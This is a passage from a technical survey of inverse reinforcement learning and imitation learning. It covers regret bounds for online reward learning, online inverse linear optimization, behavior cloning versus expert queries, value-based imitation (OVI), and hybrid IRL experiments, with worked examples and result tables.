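which at each step takes the average loss on all the data so far and squares its slope at the current weights. Local regret is zero if the weights are always at a flat point, even a poor one. Liu and Zhu prove that over T steps it grows at most on the order of √T × log T, provided that the reward changes smoothly with θ and the environment soon forgets its starting state. For linear rewards, they prove that the ordinary regret grows at most as log T.

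These bounds are weak evidence that the updates help, because the losses are discounted. With γ = 0.9, all the steps after the first 50 together carry only 0.5% of the total weight. Both kinds of regret would stay below a constant that doesn't depend on T even if the learner never moved from θ̄.

The experiments are more informative. Three simulated robots had to maintain a target speed for 1,000 steps, and a simulated investor with a particular risk tolerance traded stocks at real prices from 2021. The table shows the learned policy's total reward after the learner had seen the whole trajectory, averaged over 10 test tasks.

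| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trajectories, with prior | −215 | −655 | −477 | 387 |
| Completed trajectories, no prior | −387 | −892 | −670 | 257 |
| Steps so far only, with prior | −548 | −962 | −691 | 192 |
| Steps so far only, no prior | −765 | −1,349 | −1,112 | 72 |
| Batch learning from the whole trajectory, with prior | −209 | −648 | −456 | 390 |
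| Expert | −182 | −634 | −422 | 403 |

The full method came close to batch learning in every task. On HalfCheetah, it performed about as well as the expert after seeing 400 steps, while the version without a prior needed more than 900. In a simulated shooting, it predicted a route to the right place every time after 80 of 140 steps. However, the prior came from trajectories that Liu and Zhu had collected on related tasks, 50 of them in the robot and stock tests. The learner could update quickly partly because it had this offline data from other experts.

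### Reweighting a set of candidate rewards

A different approach keeps a list of candidate rewards and adjusts their weights. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions with many correct answers. In each round, the learner answers a question and then sees one correct answer from a demonstrator, but it isn't told whether its own answer was also correct.

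In the simplest version, each candidate classifies every possible answer as correct or incorrect. All candidates start with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it. After the demonstration, it applies two rules:

- If a candidate rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If a candidate accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

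Suppose a navigation app considers three kinds of driver: one who accepts any free road, one who accepts any fast road and one who accepts any quiet road. Each kind starts with a weight of 1, and a road's weight is the total for the kinds of driver who would accept it. In the first round, the options are a lake road, which is free, fast and noisy, and a hill road, which is free, slow and quiet. Both roads have a weight of 2. The app suggests the lake road, but the driver takes the hill road. This rules out the driver who wants fast roads and doubles the weight of the one who wants quiet roads. In the second round, the options are a noisy free street and a quiet toll road. The app suggests the toll road, which has a weight of 2 against the street's 1, and the driver takes it.

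| Candidate | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any free road | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any fast road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any quiet road | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the candidates that double cannot outweigh those that drop to zero. The true candidate never drops to zero, and its weight doubles with each mistake the learner makes. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total N, the number of candidates. The learner therefore makes at most log₂N mistakes. With three candidates, the limit is one mistake, which the app made in the first round.

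Without the doubling, the second round would have been a tie, and the app could have made a second mistake. Joshi and colleagues show that a simple majority vote among the remaining candidates can make up to N − 1 mistakes. With a million candidates, the worst case for this vote is at least 499,999 mistakes, compared with 19 when weights double.

If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, or rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, the learner adjusts the weights more gently, with a step size η between 0 and 1. Its total shortfall from the best possible reward is then at most

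(1 + 2η) × (the demonstrator's shortfall) + log(N)/η.

With a million candidates and a demonstrator who loses 100 in total, the best η is about 0.26, and the learner loses at most 205. Choosing this η requires knowing roughly how good the demonstrator is. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) removes this requirement for a learner that can give several answers per round and is scored on the best one.

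A regret bound also gives a guarantee for a fixed dataset, through online-to-batch conversion. The learner goes through m logged examples once and saves the policy it had before each one. To answer a new question, it picks one of the m saved policies at random. Each policy was fixed before the learner saw the next example, so that example is a fair test of it, and a small total loss over the log implies a small average loss on new questions of the same kind. For optimal demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall on a new question is at most

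(16 log N + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, a shortfall of 0.05 takes about 5,300 examples. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many examples, or four times as many in the worst case if the demonstrator is imperfect.

Like the guarantees for matching an expert's return, this one covers the quality of the answers but does not identify the reward.

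### Infinitely many candidates

If reward weights can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates, so log N is infinite. The learner could use a finite grid of candidates, but it may lose a little in every round if the true reward lies between grid points. A finer grid reduces this loss but contains more candidates. With d weights, the best compromise gives a total loss of about d × log T, which grows with the number of rounds T.

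*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) removed the dependence on T by combining votes from grids of every fineness. At each level j, a candidate accepts any option that scores close enough to the best under that candidate, and the tolerance halves from one level to the next. The learner loses more than 2⁻ʲ in at most log₂Nⱼ + j rounds, where Nⱼ is the number of candidates at level j. This limit grows in proportion to d × j, while the size of the losses halves at each level, so the total loss stays on the order of d however long the stream runs. An imperfect demonstrator adds at most a constant multiple of their own loss. By online-to-batch conversion, the expected loss after m examples is on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/m.

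In a 512-round test against an adversary that looked for the learner's mistakes, the combined vote lost 2.07 on average, compared with 21.32 and 88.92 for two single grids. Dewasurendra also ran a test on ratings from the film site MovieLens, in which the learner chose from ten films a user had rated and then saw which one the user had rated highest. Over 256 rounds and ten users, the combined vote lost 3.53 on average, compared with 7.74 for a method that keeps a single reward estimate. Choosing the user's own top-rated film each time lost 14.82, because the test scored choices with a model fitted to the ratings. This is evidence that the vote can recover from noisy demonstrations, but not that it predicts users' tastes.

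The number of candidates can grow as fast as T raised to a multiple of d, so the general method is practical only when there are very few weights. The vote also doesn't produce a single current reward, which many users of streaming IRL want.

### Low regret without the right weights

For linear rewards, newer methods avoid both problems. In online inverse linear optimization, the learner sees a menu of options, recommends one, and then sees which one the expert prefers. Regret is the total value lost by the recommendations, measured by the expert's weights. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gave an efficient algorithm with regret on the order of d × log T. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (September 2026) removed the log T while keeping a single estimate of the weights. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*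 (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the order to √d, but its randomized method has no polynomial bound on its running time.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached a regret bound of order √d in October with an efficient, deterministic algorithm that keeps a single estimate of the weights. If the weights and options are d-dimensional vectors of length at most 1, the algorithm's total regret stays below 13√d for any number of rounds. Each observation moves the estimate, and the algorithm takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored. It cancels this shortening if the estimate later moves far enough away.

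No learner can improve on √d regret by more than a constant factor. An adversary can give each of d features a weight of +1/√d or −1/√d at random. In each round, it offers two options that differ only in one new feature, which is +1 in one option and −1 in the other. Earlier rounds don't help the learner choose, so it loses 2/√d half the time, which adds up to √d on average over d rounds.

Refitting the full log can be worse than these updates. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) describes a lower bound of order d × log T for a class of methods that always choose weights consistent with all the data. When the menus are random, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) achieves this rate by refitting. It also notes that another refitting rule, which uses the center of the smallest ball around the consistent weights,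 can keep incurring loss at a constant rate when an adversary picks the menus.

These results don't guarantee that the learner recovers the true weights. Gupta and colleagues prove only that the estimate's distance from the true weights stays within 1.46 times their maximum possible length, and an initial guess of zero is already within that length. Regret counts only losses on the menus that appear, so a learner that has seen only the valley road and the old bridge can have very low regret and still fail when the city widens the bridge.

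Real experts also make mistakes, so *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) compares the learner with the user's actual choices. If the user loses D in total through poor choices, the learner's additional loss is at most on the order of C + √(C × D), where C depends on the range of possible weights and options but not on the number of rounds.

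### When the expert changes

All the regret bounds so far compare the learner with one fixed reward. If the driver's goals change, a learner that weights all its data equally adapts slowly. Suppose a driver takes the valley road on 65% of 100 evenings and then, after starting a new job, on only 35%. After 33 more evenings, the overall average is still 58%. Li and Burdick's update with a constant step size of 0.1 would close about two-thirds of the gap in the same time, because old observations gradually lose their influence. But the estimate never settles. Even if the driver's goals stay the same, a single evening on the bridge lowers the predicted share for the valley road by about 2 percentage points.

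Li and Burdick mention changing preferences as a reason to learn online, but keep the reward fixed in their tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyzes how well a learner with a constant step size tracks a reward that jumps at random times unknown to the learner.

Setting weights to zero is riskier. In the navigation example, the candidate that accepts any free road has a weight of zero after two rounds. If the driver then stops caring about noise and takes a noisy free road, the last remaining candidate also drops to zero, leaving the app with no candidates to vote. The gentler update keeps every weight above zero, but in its guarantee, the driver's new choices count as mistakes under the old reward.

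Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, compares the learner with the expert's changing weights instead. This dynamic regret is at most on the order of

√T × (1 + V),

where V is the total distance the weights move. Over 10,000 rounds, a single jump of size 1 gives 200, ignoring constants. A steady drift of 0.01 per round gives about 10,100, which is no better than losing 1 in every round. The bound is therefore useful for occasional changes but not for constant drift.

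With a fixed log, the learner can fit the whole history at once and penalize changes in the weights from one period to the next. In two simulated allocation problems, Cha found that this gave a compromise between a fixed reward, which adapted too little, and separate fits for each period, which varied too much. Some assumption about how the reward changes is necessary because a changing reward makes IRL more ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* notes that the ambiguity can arise again at every time step, and so prefers rewards that switch as rarely as possible.

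People can change their behavior while their goals stay the same. A driver new to an area might try a toll bridge, get stuck a few times and switch to the valley road. An IRL algorithm that assumes the driver already knew the roads could conclude that the driver has started to dislike tolls. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) instead models the demonstrator as still learning. In several test domains, such demonstrators revealed more about the reward than ones whose behavior stayed the same, because the way they changed ruled out some rewards that would otherwise fit. In most cases, inference worked well even when the model's parameters for how the demonstrator learns were wrong.

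## Theorems on whether interaction helps to match the expert

Many people who collect demonstrations want a reward function only as a means to a policy that earns as much as the expert. Instead of IRL, they could use behavior cloning, which needs only a log of the expert's trips. The usual objection to cloning is that its mistakes compound.

Suppose a driver passes H junctions on the way home and earns 1 for taking the right road at each. A cloned policy picks the wrong road at 1% of the junctions on the driver's route. The log has no examples from anywhere else, so after its first mistake the policy stays off the route and earns nothing more. It makes its first mistake at junction t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) and then loses H − t + 1. The average loss is 0.53 with 10 junctions, 1.97 with 20 and 7.23 with 40, so doubling the trip nearly quadruples the loss. A policy that returned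 to the route after every mistake would lose only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on average.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a policy has an error rate of ε in the expert's states and each reward is between 0 and 1, its total reward over a horizon of H steps is at most about εH² below the expert's. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the learner chooses the actions and the expert names the right action in each state the learner reaches. The learner therefore gets examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. If ε is instead the error rate in the states the learner reaches, and a single mistake lowers the total reward by at most μ when the expert makes all the later decisions, the loss is at most μεH. This bound grows linearly with H when μ is a constant.

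### Limits in finite tables

These bounds take the error rate as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, instead ask how small the loss can be after n expert trips in an environment with S states. The expert is deterministic, but its policy may differ at each time step. Cloning makes no mistakes in states that appear in the log. If the expert visits a state with probability p at some step, the log misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the state adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate. This is at most 0.37/n, so the error rate for S states is at most 0.37S/n, and the loss is at most on the order of SH²/n.

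They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during n episodes of its own. In the hard example, a wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. The learner has to guess in states it has never seen, and querying the expert after a wrong guess is useless because the expert could not leave that state either.

Queries do help when mistakes are reversible. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a mistake reduces total reward by at most μ, a learner with expert queries can reduce its loss to about μSH/n. Without interaction, the worst case is still SH²/n, even for μ = 1, because the log doesn't contain the action that would undo the mistake.

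Knowing the dynamics also helps, and many IRL methods assume this knowledge. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm from the 2020 paper, splits the log in half and copies the expert in every state from the first half. For trips in the second half that leave these states at some point, it estimates how often they reach each state and action. With the dynamics known, it can calculate the same frequencies for any policy. It then picks the policy whose frequencies are closest to the expert's.

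Only about a fraction SH/n of the expert's trips leave the copied states, so the error in the estimated frequencies is about √(S × (SH/n)/n) = S√H/n at each step. Adding this up over H steps gives a loss on the order of SH^1.5/n. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that the exponent of 1.5 cannot be lowered in general.

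The table gives the worst-case rates for a deterministic expert. The last column is for 20 states, 100 steps and μ = 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Learner's access | Cost of one mistake | Loss after n trips | Trips for a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of expert trips | Any, or at most μ | SH²/n | 200,000 |
| Expert queries | Any | SH²/n | 200,000 |
| Expert queries | At most μ | μSH/n | 2,000 |
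| Log and known dynamics | Any | SH^1.5/n | 20,000 |

None of these rates requires the expert to be optimal. IRL assumes an optimal expert, and Rajaraman and colleagues show that this assumption can help when the learner knows the dynamics. With three states and a reward only at the end of the episode, a learner can use it to achieve a loss on the order of 1/n, however long the episode is. Without the assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a loss as low as √H/n. If the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

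### Moment matching

A learner that can act in the environment can also compare its own trips with the expert's. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks, from a given class, the function whose average differs most between the learner's trips and the expert's. These averages are called moments. If the largest difference is small and the class contains the function that determines the true loss, the learner does nearly as well as the expert.

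There are three ways to set up the comparison. The table gives the loss when the average difference per step is at most ε, leaving out constants.

| What the learner compares | Functions in the class | Access needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rewards on its own trips and the expert's | Rewards | Log and environment | εH |
| Its actions and the expert's, in the expert's states | Values under the learner's policy | Log only | εH² |
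| Its actions and the expert's, in its own states | Values under the expert's policy | Environment and expert queries | μεH |

Suppose the first of 100 junctions has a ramp to a highway with no exits. The learner takes the ramp on 10% of trips and otherwise drives exactly like the expert. In the expert's states, its actions differ from the expert's only 0.1% of the time on average, because it disagrees at one junction in 100 on a tenth of the trips. But on its own trips, it spends 10% of its time on the highway and loses 10 out of 100 in reward. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore permits a loss of 10 if the learner compares actions in the expert's states, but only about 0.1 if it compares total rewards.

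IRL usually compares total rewards, as in the maximum-entropy update, so it needs the environment or its dynamics but no expert queries. (Finding a good policy for each new reward can require a lot of exploration, which the bound does not count.)

A bound that is linear in ε also doesn't mean the learner needs fewer demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues note that estimates of the expert's frequencies usually converge only as 1/√n. With S states, matching these frequencies directly gives a loss of about H√(S/n), compared with SH²/n for cloning. In the example with 20 states and 100 steps, a loss of 10 takes 2,000 trips with frequency matching and 20,000 with cloning, but a loss of 0.1 takes 20 million trips with matching and 2 million with cloning.

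### The reply from behavior cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning often needs far fewer demonstrations than the older analysis suggests. They use the log loss, which adds up −log π(a|s) over all logged states and actions. Minimizing it selects the policy that makes the log most likely. Their simplest theorem assumes that:

- the learner chooses from a class of N policies that contains the expert's own (policy realizability);
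- the total reward of every episode lies between 0 and R;
- the expert is deterministic, though not necessarily optimal.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear in this bound. With a million policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 trips are enough to keep the loss to at most 1% of R, whether a trip has 10 junctions or 1,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, as the best bounds for DAgger do.

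The proof counts mistakes per trip instead of per junction. Until the cloned policy and the expert first disagree, their trips are identical. The chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving, so the expert's trips are enough to bound it. A trip with a disagreement loses at most R. In the opening example, an error rate of 1% per junction spoils 33% of trips with 40 junctions, but under the theorem's assumptions, the share of spoiled trips shrinks as 1/n regardless of their length.

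The number of policies N can depend on the horizon, however. If the learner uses one policy at every step, such as a single neural network, N need not grow with H. If it chooses a separate policy for each step from N₁ options, then N = N₁ᴴ and log N = H × log N₁, which brings back the missing factor of H. The environments of Rajaraman and colleagues are of this kind, so the two results are consistent. For a deterministic expert and rewards of up to 1 per step, the upper bounds on the loss grow with the horizon as follows:

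| Method | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with log loss | H | H² |
| Expert queries, when a mistake costs at most μ | μH | μH |

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With just two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, every algorithm can lose on the order of H/n, even if it queries the expert. Queries therefore cannot improve the rate for all classes of shared policies, though they can still help with particular classes.

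For instance, an environment may contain a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's action would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that visits that state and queries the expert can identify the policy in a number of episodes that depends only on δ. Cloning gets no data from that state, and DAgger does not seek it out, so both can lose on the order of H/n.

If the expert acts randomly, the loss shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. When R = H, learning a useful policy can then take on the order of H² trips even with only two candidate policies, and queries do not change this worst case. The horizon can matter again if the class contains only an approximation of the expert's policy. In examples from *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), cloning loses on the order of εH² even though one step is enough to undo a mistake.

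Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total was the same for every horizon. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in either. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, and so did a measure of the expert network's complexity. The imitator always had the same network architecture as the expert, so policy realizability held by design.

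These guarantees apply only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that if the dynamics change, a cloned policy can do arbitrarily badly even with infinite data. Besides the original demonstrations, their learner sees which states the expert visits in the new environment, but not the expert's actions there. It follows one policy that agrees with the demonstrations, and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also agree with them would act differently. This limits the damage, but the learner then has no action to take. If it had the right reward and the new dynamics, it could plan a new route.

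### Representing the expert's values

Sometimes the expert's policy is much more complicated than the task. Suppose a driver sets out from one of a million addresses and has two equally good roads home. Out of habit, the driver prefers one road from some addresses and the other from the rest. There are 2^1,000,000 possible habits, so a class that contains all of them has a log N of about 693,000. But the expert's value function is easy to represent, because it assigns the same value to both roads from each address.

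In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can do if it can represent only the expert's value function Q, where Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. This assumption, called value realizability, means that the learner's class of candidate functions contains Q. The learner never observes rewards, so it can't estimate Q directly from its trajectories.

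It can use an identity that also underlies the comparison of actions in the learner's own states:

expert's return − learner's return = Σₕ E[Qₕ(s, expert's action) − Qₕ(s, learner's action)],

where E averages over the states that the learner reaches at step h. The learner does not know which candidate is the true Q, so it looks for a policy that leaves only a small difference under every candidate.

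Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), does this one time step, or layer, at a time:

1. The learner follows the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps until it reaches step h, then asks for the expert's action there. It repeats this many times to build a dataset for the step.
2. It starts with a policy for step h that gives every action the same probability.
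3. It finds the candidate Q under which the expert's actions beat the current policy by the most, on average over the dataset.
4. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, and uses the average of the K policies at step h from then on.

The order matters because the states at step h depend on the choices at all earlier steps. If the learner updated all its policies at once, each update would change the states on which it compares them. OVI finishes the earlier steps first, so the same dataset works for all K rounds.

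Suppose the expert always goes left at a junction, and there are two candidates. One gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0, and the other reverses these values. The learner starts by choosing each road with probability 50%. The expert's expected value is 0.5 higher than the learner's under the first candidate and 0.5 lower under the second, so the learner picks the first candidate. With η = 1, the update raises the probability of going left to 73%, and the next round raises it to 88%. If both candidates gave the two roads equal values, the policy would stay at 50%, since the choice of road would not affect the return.

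### The price of OVI's queries

Viano and colleagues prove that OVI loses at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of

H⁵ × R⁴ × log A × log(N/δ) / ε⁴

expert queries, leaving out further logarithms. N is now the number of candidate value functions, A is the number of actions, and R again bounds the total reward. Neither the number of states nor the size of a policy class appears. The number of interactions with the environment has the same bound with one more factor of H.

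With H = 10, R = 1, five actions, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 27 billion queries, while cloning from the class of 2^1,000,000 policies has a bound of only 55 million trips for the same loss. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and reduces the number of queries to the order of H³R² × log(N/δ)/ε², or about 1.7 million here, but its number of learner episodes still grows as 1/ε⁴. Another variant achieves 1/ε² for both, but it has to work through a fine grid of value functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

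OVI needs to query the expert in the states that the learner reaches. Standard IRL works from fixed demonstrations and either interacts only with the environment or knows its dynamics, so OVI's guarantee does not apply to it.

Another theorem in the paper is discouraging for IRL. Even a learner that knows the true reward, can explore, and can query the expert needs on the order of X/ε episodes to come within ε of the expert's return in some two-step environments with about X states. The learner knows from the reward which states are good, but not which actions lead to them, and it has to find this out state by state unless the dynamics have some simpler structure. The expert's value function already includes this information.

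The table summarizes when the number of episodes can stay small, meaning it grows only with the logarithm of the class size and modest powers of the other quantities.

| What the learner's class contains | Expert trips only | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

### Why a log is not enough

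The offline entry for value functions comes from two impossibility results. In a simple version of the problem, two roads lead home, and each has a fork with one correct exit. Both roads are equally good for someone who knows the exits, but the expert always takes the left road. The log therefore contains no evidence about which exit is correct on the right road. A learner that chooses by value alone rates the roads equally, so it takes the right road half the time and picks the wrong exit on half of those trips. If a wrong exit adds a loss of 1, the learner's average loss is 0.25, however long the log is.

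Viano and colleagues prove a bound of this size for any offline method that turns combinations of candidate value functions into action probabilities. In their example, which has three states and two candidates, cloning would avoid the trap by always going left. The second theorem also covers cloning, because it uses many starting states and a learner that copies the expert has to see what the expert does in most of them. With about X states, two steps and only two candidate value functions, every offline algorithm needs on the order of X/ε expert trips in the worst case. By contrast, a single expert query in the right place can show which exit to take.

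Offline learning becomes possible again if the expert is optimal and visits enough of the states that other policies would reach. Viano and colleagues prove this for SPOIL, an earlier offline method based on value functions, but do not consider this coverage condition easy to satisfy.

### Experiments with smaller networks

To test whether values are easier to represent in practice, Viano and colleagues trained experts on four standard control tasks. The experts' networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, while the learners' had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 neurons each. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert answers along the learner's own trajectories. The results are averages over 50 runs.

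With 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, especially on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. This fits the theory, because SPOIL's original guarantee requires a class that contains the value functions of all the policies it generates.

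DAgger also queried the expert, so queries alone don't explain OVI's advantage. But none of the four methods combined fixed demonstrations with free exploration, as standard IRL does, so the comparison doesn't show how well such a method would do with a small network. The theorem also doesn't cover the version of OVI used in the experiments, which was simplified to learn one policy for all time steps.

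A further test used an artificial environment with a very large number of equally good policies. OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, but OVI did not learn to predict what the expert would do. The distribution of its trajectories stayed as far from the expert's as before, while DAgger's moved closer.

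## Experiments on reducing exploration during reward learning

Most interactive IRL algorithms search for a good policy under every reward they consider. They do this in a loop:

1. Adjust the reward so that the expert's episodes score higher than the learner's.
2. Train a policy to score well under the new reward.
3. Collect new episodes with this policy and go back to step 1.

In adversarial versions, such as generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the reward is a neural network trained to distinguish the expert's episodes from the learner's.

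Most of the interaction with the environment happens in step 2. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) typically train the policy for 10,000 environment steps between reward updates, while each update uses four episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Training the policy can take far longer if high rewards are hard to find.

### A tree with 1,024 paths

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree to prove that the standard loop can need on the order of Aᴴ interactions to get even half of the best possible return, where A is the number of actions and H the horizon. In a small example of such a tree, an episode consists of ten left-or-right decisions, and every sequence leads to a different endpoint. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints has a reward, and the expert reaches it by always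 going left. A learner that starts at the top gets no feedback until it happens to reach that endpoint, so it may have to try all 1,024 paths, which takes 10,240 steps. If the next update moves the reward to another endpoint, the search starts again.

Now suppose the learner can start in any state on the expert's path. It starts just before the tenth decision, tries both actions, and finds that left leads to the reward. It then starts before the ninth decision, tries both actions there, and goes left at the tenth, which it has already solved. Continuing backward, it runs two tests at each of the ten decisions, or 20 in total. The tests get longer as the starting point moves back, so they take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110 steps. With 20 decisions, the learner would need 40 tests and 420 steps, even though there are more than a million possible paths.

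Behavior cloning would solve this tree from a single demonstration, without interaction with the environment. The loop is worth running only if the learner sometimes leaves the expert's path and has to recover.

### Competing with the expert

Starting from the expert's states does not always lead to the best policy for the current reward. Suppose the reward is 1 at the expert's endpoint and 2 at an endpoint that the learner has never reached. The learner may settle for 1. Ren and colleagues prove that this is good enough for imitation, as long as the learner's policies do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards:

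- The policies' average shortfall under the true reward is at most their largest average shortfall under any single reward in the class.
- The updates pick rewards that separate the expert from the learner, so the average shortfall under the chosen rewards is nearly as large as that maximum. The difference shrinks as the number of rounds grows.
- If the learner keeps up with the expert under the chosen rewards, its shortfall under the true reward must therefore also be small.

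This shortcut is less suitable for someone who wants to use the learned reward itself. A learner that searched the whole tree would find the endpoint with a reward of 2, and the next update could lower that reward. Without that search, the false reward can remain, and an agent that later plans with the learned reward may choose that endpoint. The experiments below measure how well the learner's policy performs, not whether the learned reward is correct.

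### Resets to expert states

Swamy and colleagues turn the backward method into an algorithm that learns a separate policy for each time step. With N candidate policies and M candidate rewards, each time step takes at most on the order of

H³ × A² × log(NM/δ) / ε²

interactions, where ε is the error in solving that step and δ the probability of failure. The total therefore grows as H⁴ instead of exponentially.

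Unlike cloning, this method takes the learner's own later mistakes into account. For example, on a three-lane road, each of 100 steps in the left or middle lane earns a reward of 1. The expert stays in the middle. The learner's policy for the second step drifts one lane to the right on 10% of trips, and its later policies drive straight. A cloned first step stays in the middle, so the learner loses an average reward of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. If the learner instead tries different first steps and then follows its own later policies, it finds that moving left first makes the drift harmless.

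In the worst case, however, the loss is still εH², as with cloning. Resets spread the starting points over the whole route, so a mistake at the first of 100 junctions affects only 1% of the training episodes, even though it can make every real trip fail. FILTER, the practical version, therefore starts each episode from an expert state with probability α and from the usual starting state otherwise.

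Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations and a million environment steps, and on two large mazes for a four-legged robot. In the walking tasks, the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. Without these random actions, cloning matches the expert with that many demonstrations. FILTER found good policies much faster than the standard loop on four of the five tasks. An α of 0.5 worked best for walking, and an α of 1 worked best for the mazes, where exploration is harder.

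In the maze experiments, FILTER used resets but also trained on the expert's recorded actions, so its results there were not due to resets alone. When Ren and colleagues ran it on the same mazes without this extra training data, it scored zero.

### Mixing expert and learner data

HyPE, one of the two algorithms of Ren and colleagues, relies mainly on expert data to reduce exploration. The learner always begins from the usual starting state, but it fits its value estimates to a mixture of its own transitions and the expert's, scored with the current reward. This lets it learn that a state is valuable before reaching it. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, also from 2024, adds a second step, which uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of the following state.

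In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measured the separate effect of adding expert data to the training mixture. With 16 demonstrations, four simulated robots reached 90% of the expert's return after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps each. Without expert data in the mixture, one robot took 331 rounds, and the other three had not reached that level after 200, 284 and 438 rounds.

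Ren and colleagues' second algorithm, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the mixed data. It then trains the policy inside this model, where it can reset to any expert state, and uses the real environment only to check the policy and collect more data.

Ren and colleagues gave each method 64 demonstrations on four walking robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, again with random disturbances. HyPE trained for a million environment steps and HyPER for 150,000. Both achieved higher returns than cloning, the standard loop and FILTER, and their advantage was larger on the harder robots. With only 5 demonstrations, HyPE still learned faster than the other IRL methods that use no model, but HyPER did poorly, probably because there was too little data to fit an accurate model.

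On the large mazes, HyPE made some progress but did not match behavioral cloning. It outperformed cloning when Ren and colleagues added resets in the real environment. HyPER did as well as HyPE with resets, using about a tenth of the interaction and no real resets, although its model started with 80,000 recorded transitions.

### Pessimism inside the loop

Expert data shows the learner that going left in the tree leads to reward, but it doesn't rule out reward on the other paths. Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may therefore still try them all, so they train the policy with pessimistic offline algorithms. In the tree, these algorithms give going right the lowest possible value, and the learner goes left without exploring.

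The HyIRL method is still interactive. After each round, it runs the new policy in the environment, updates the reward, and adds the new episodes to the training data. The learner can therefore train on the consequences of its own mistakes, and pessimism matters less as the data covers more states.

The table shows how many rounds HyIRL took to stay at 90% of the expert's return for five rounds in a row. The results are averaged over three or four runs, with about 64 demonstrations. The first row shows a learner that mixes expert data with its own but uses no pessimism. The other rows show results with four existing offline algorithms.

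| Algorithm inside the loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism (SAC) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

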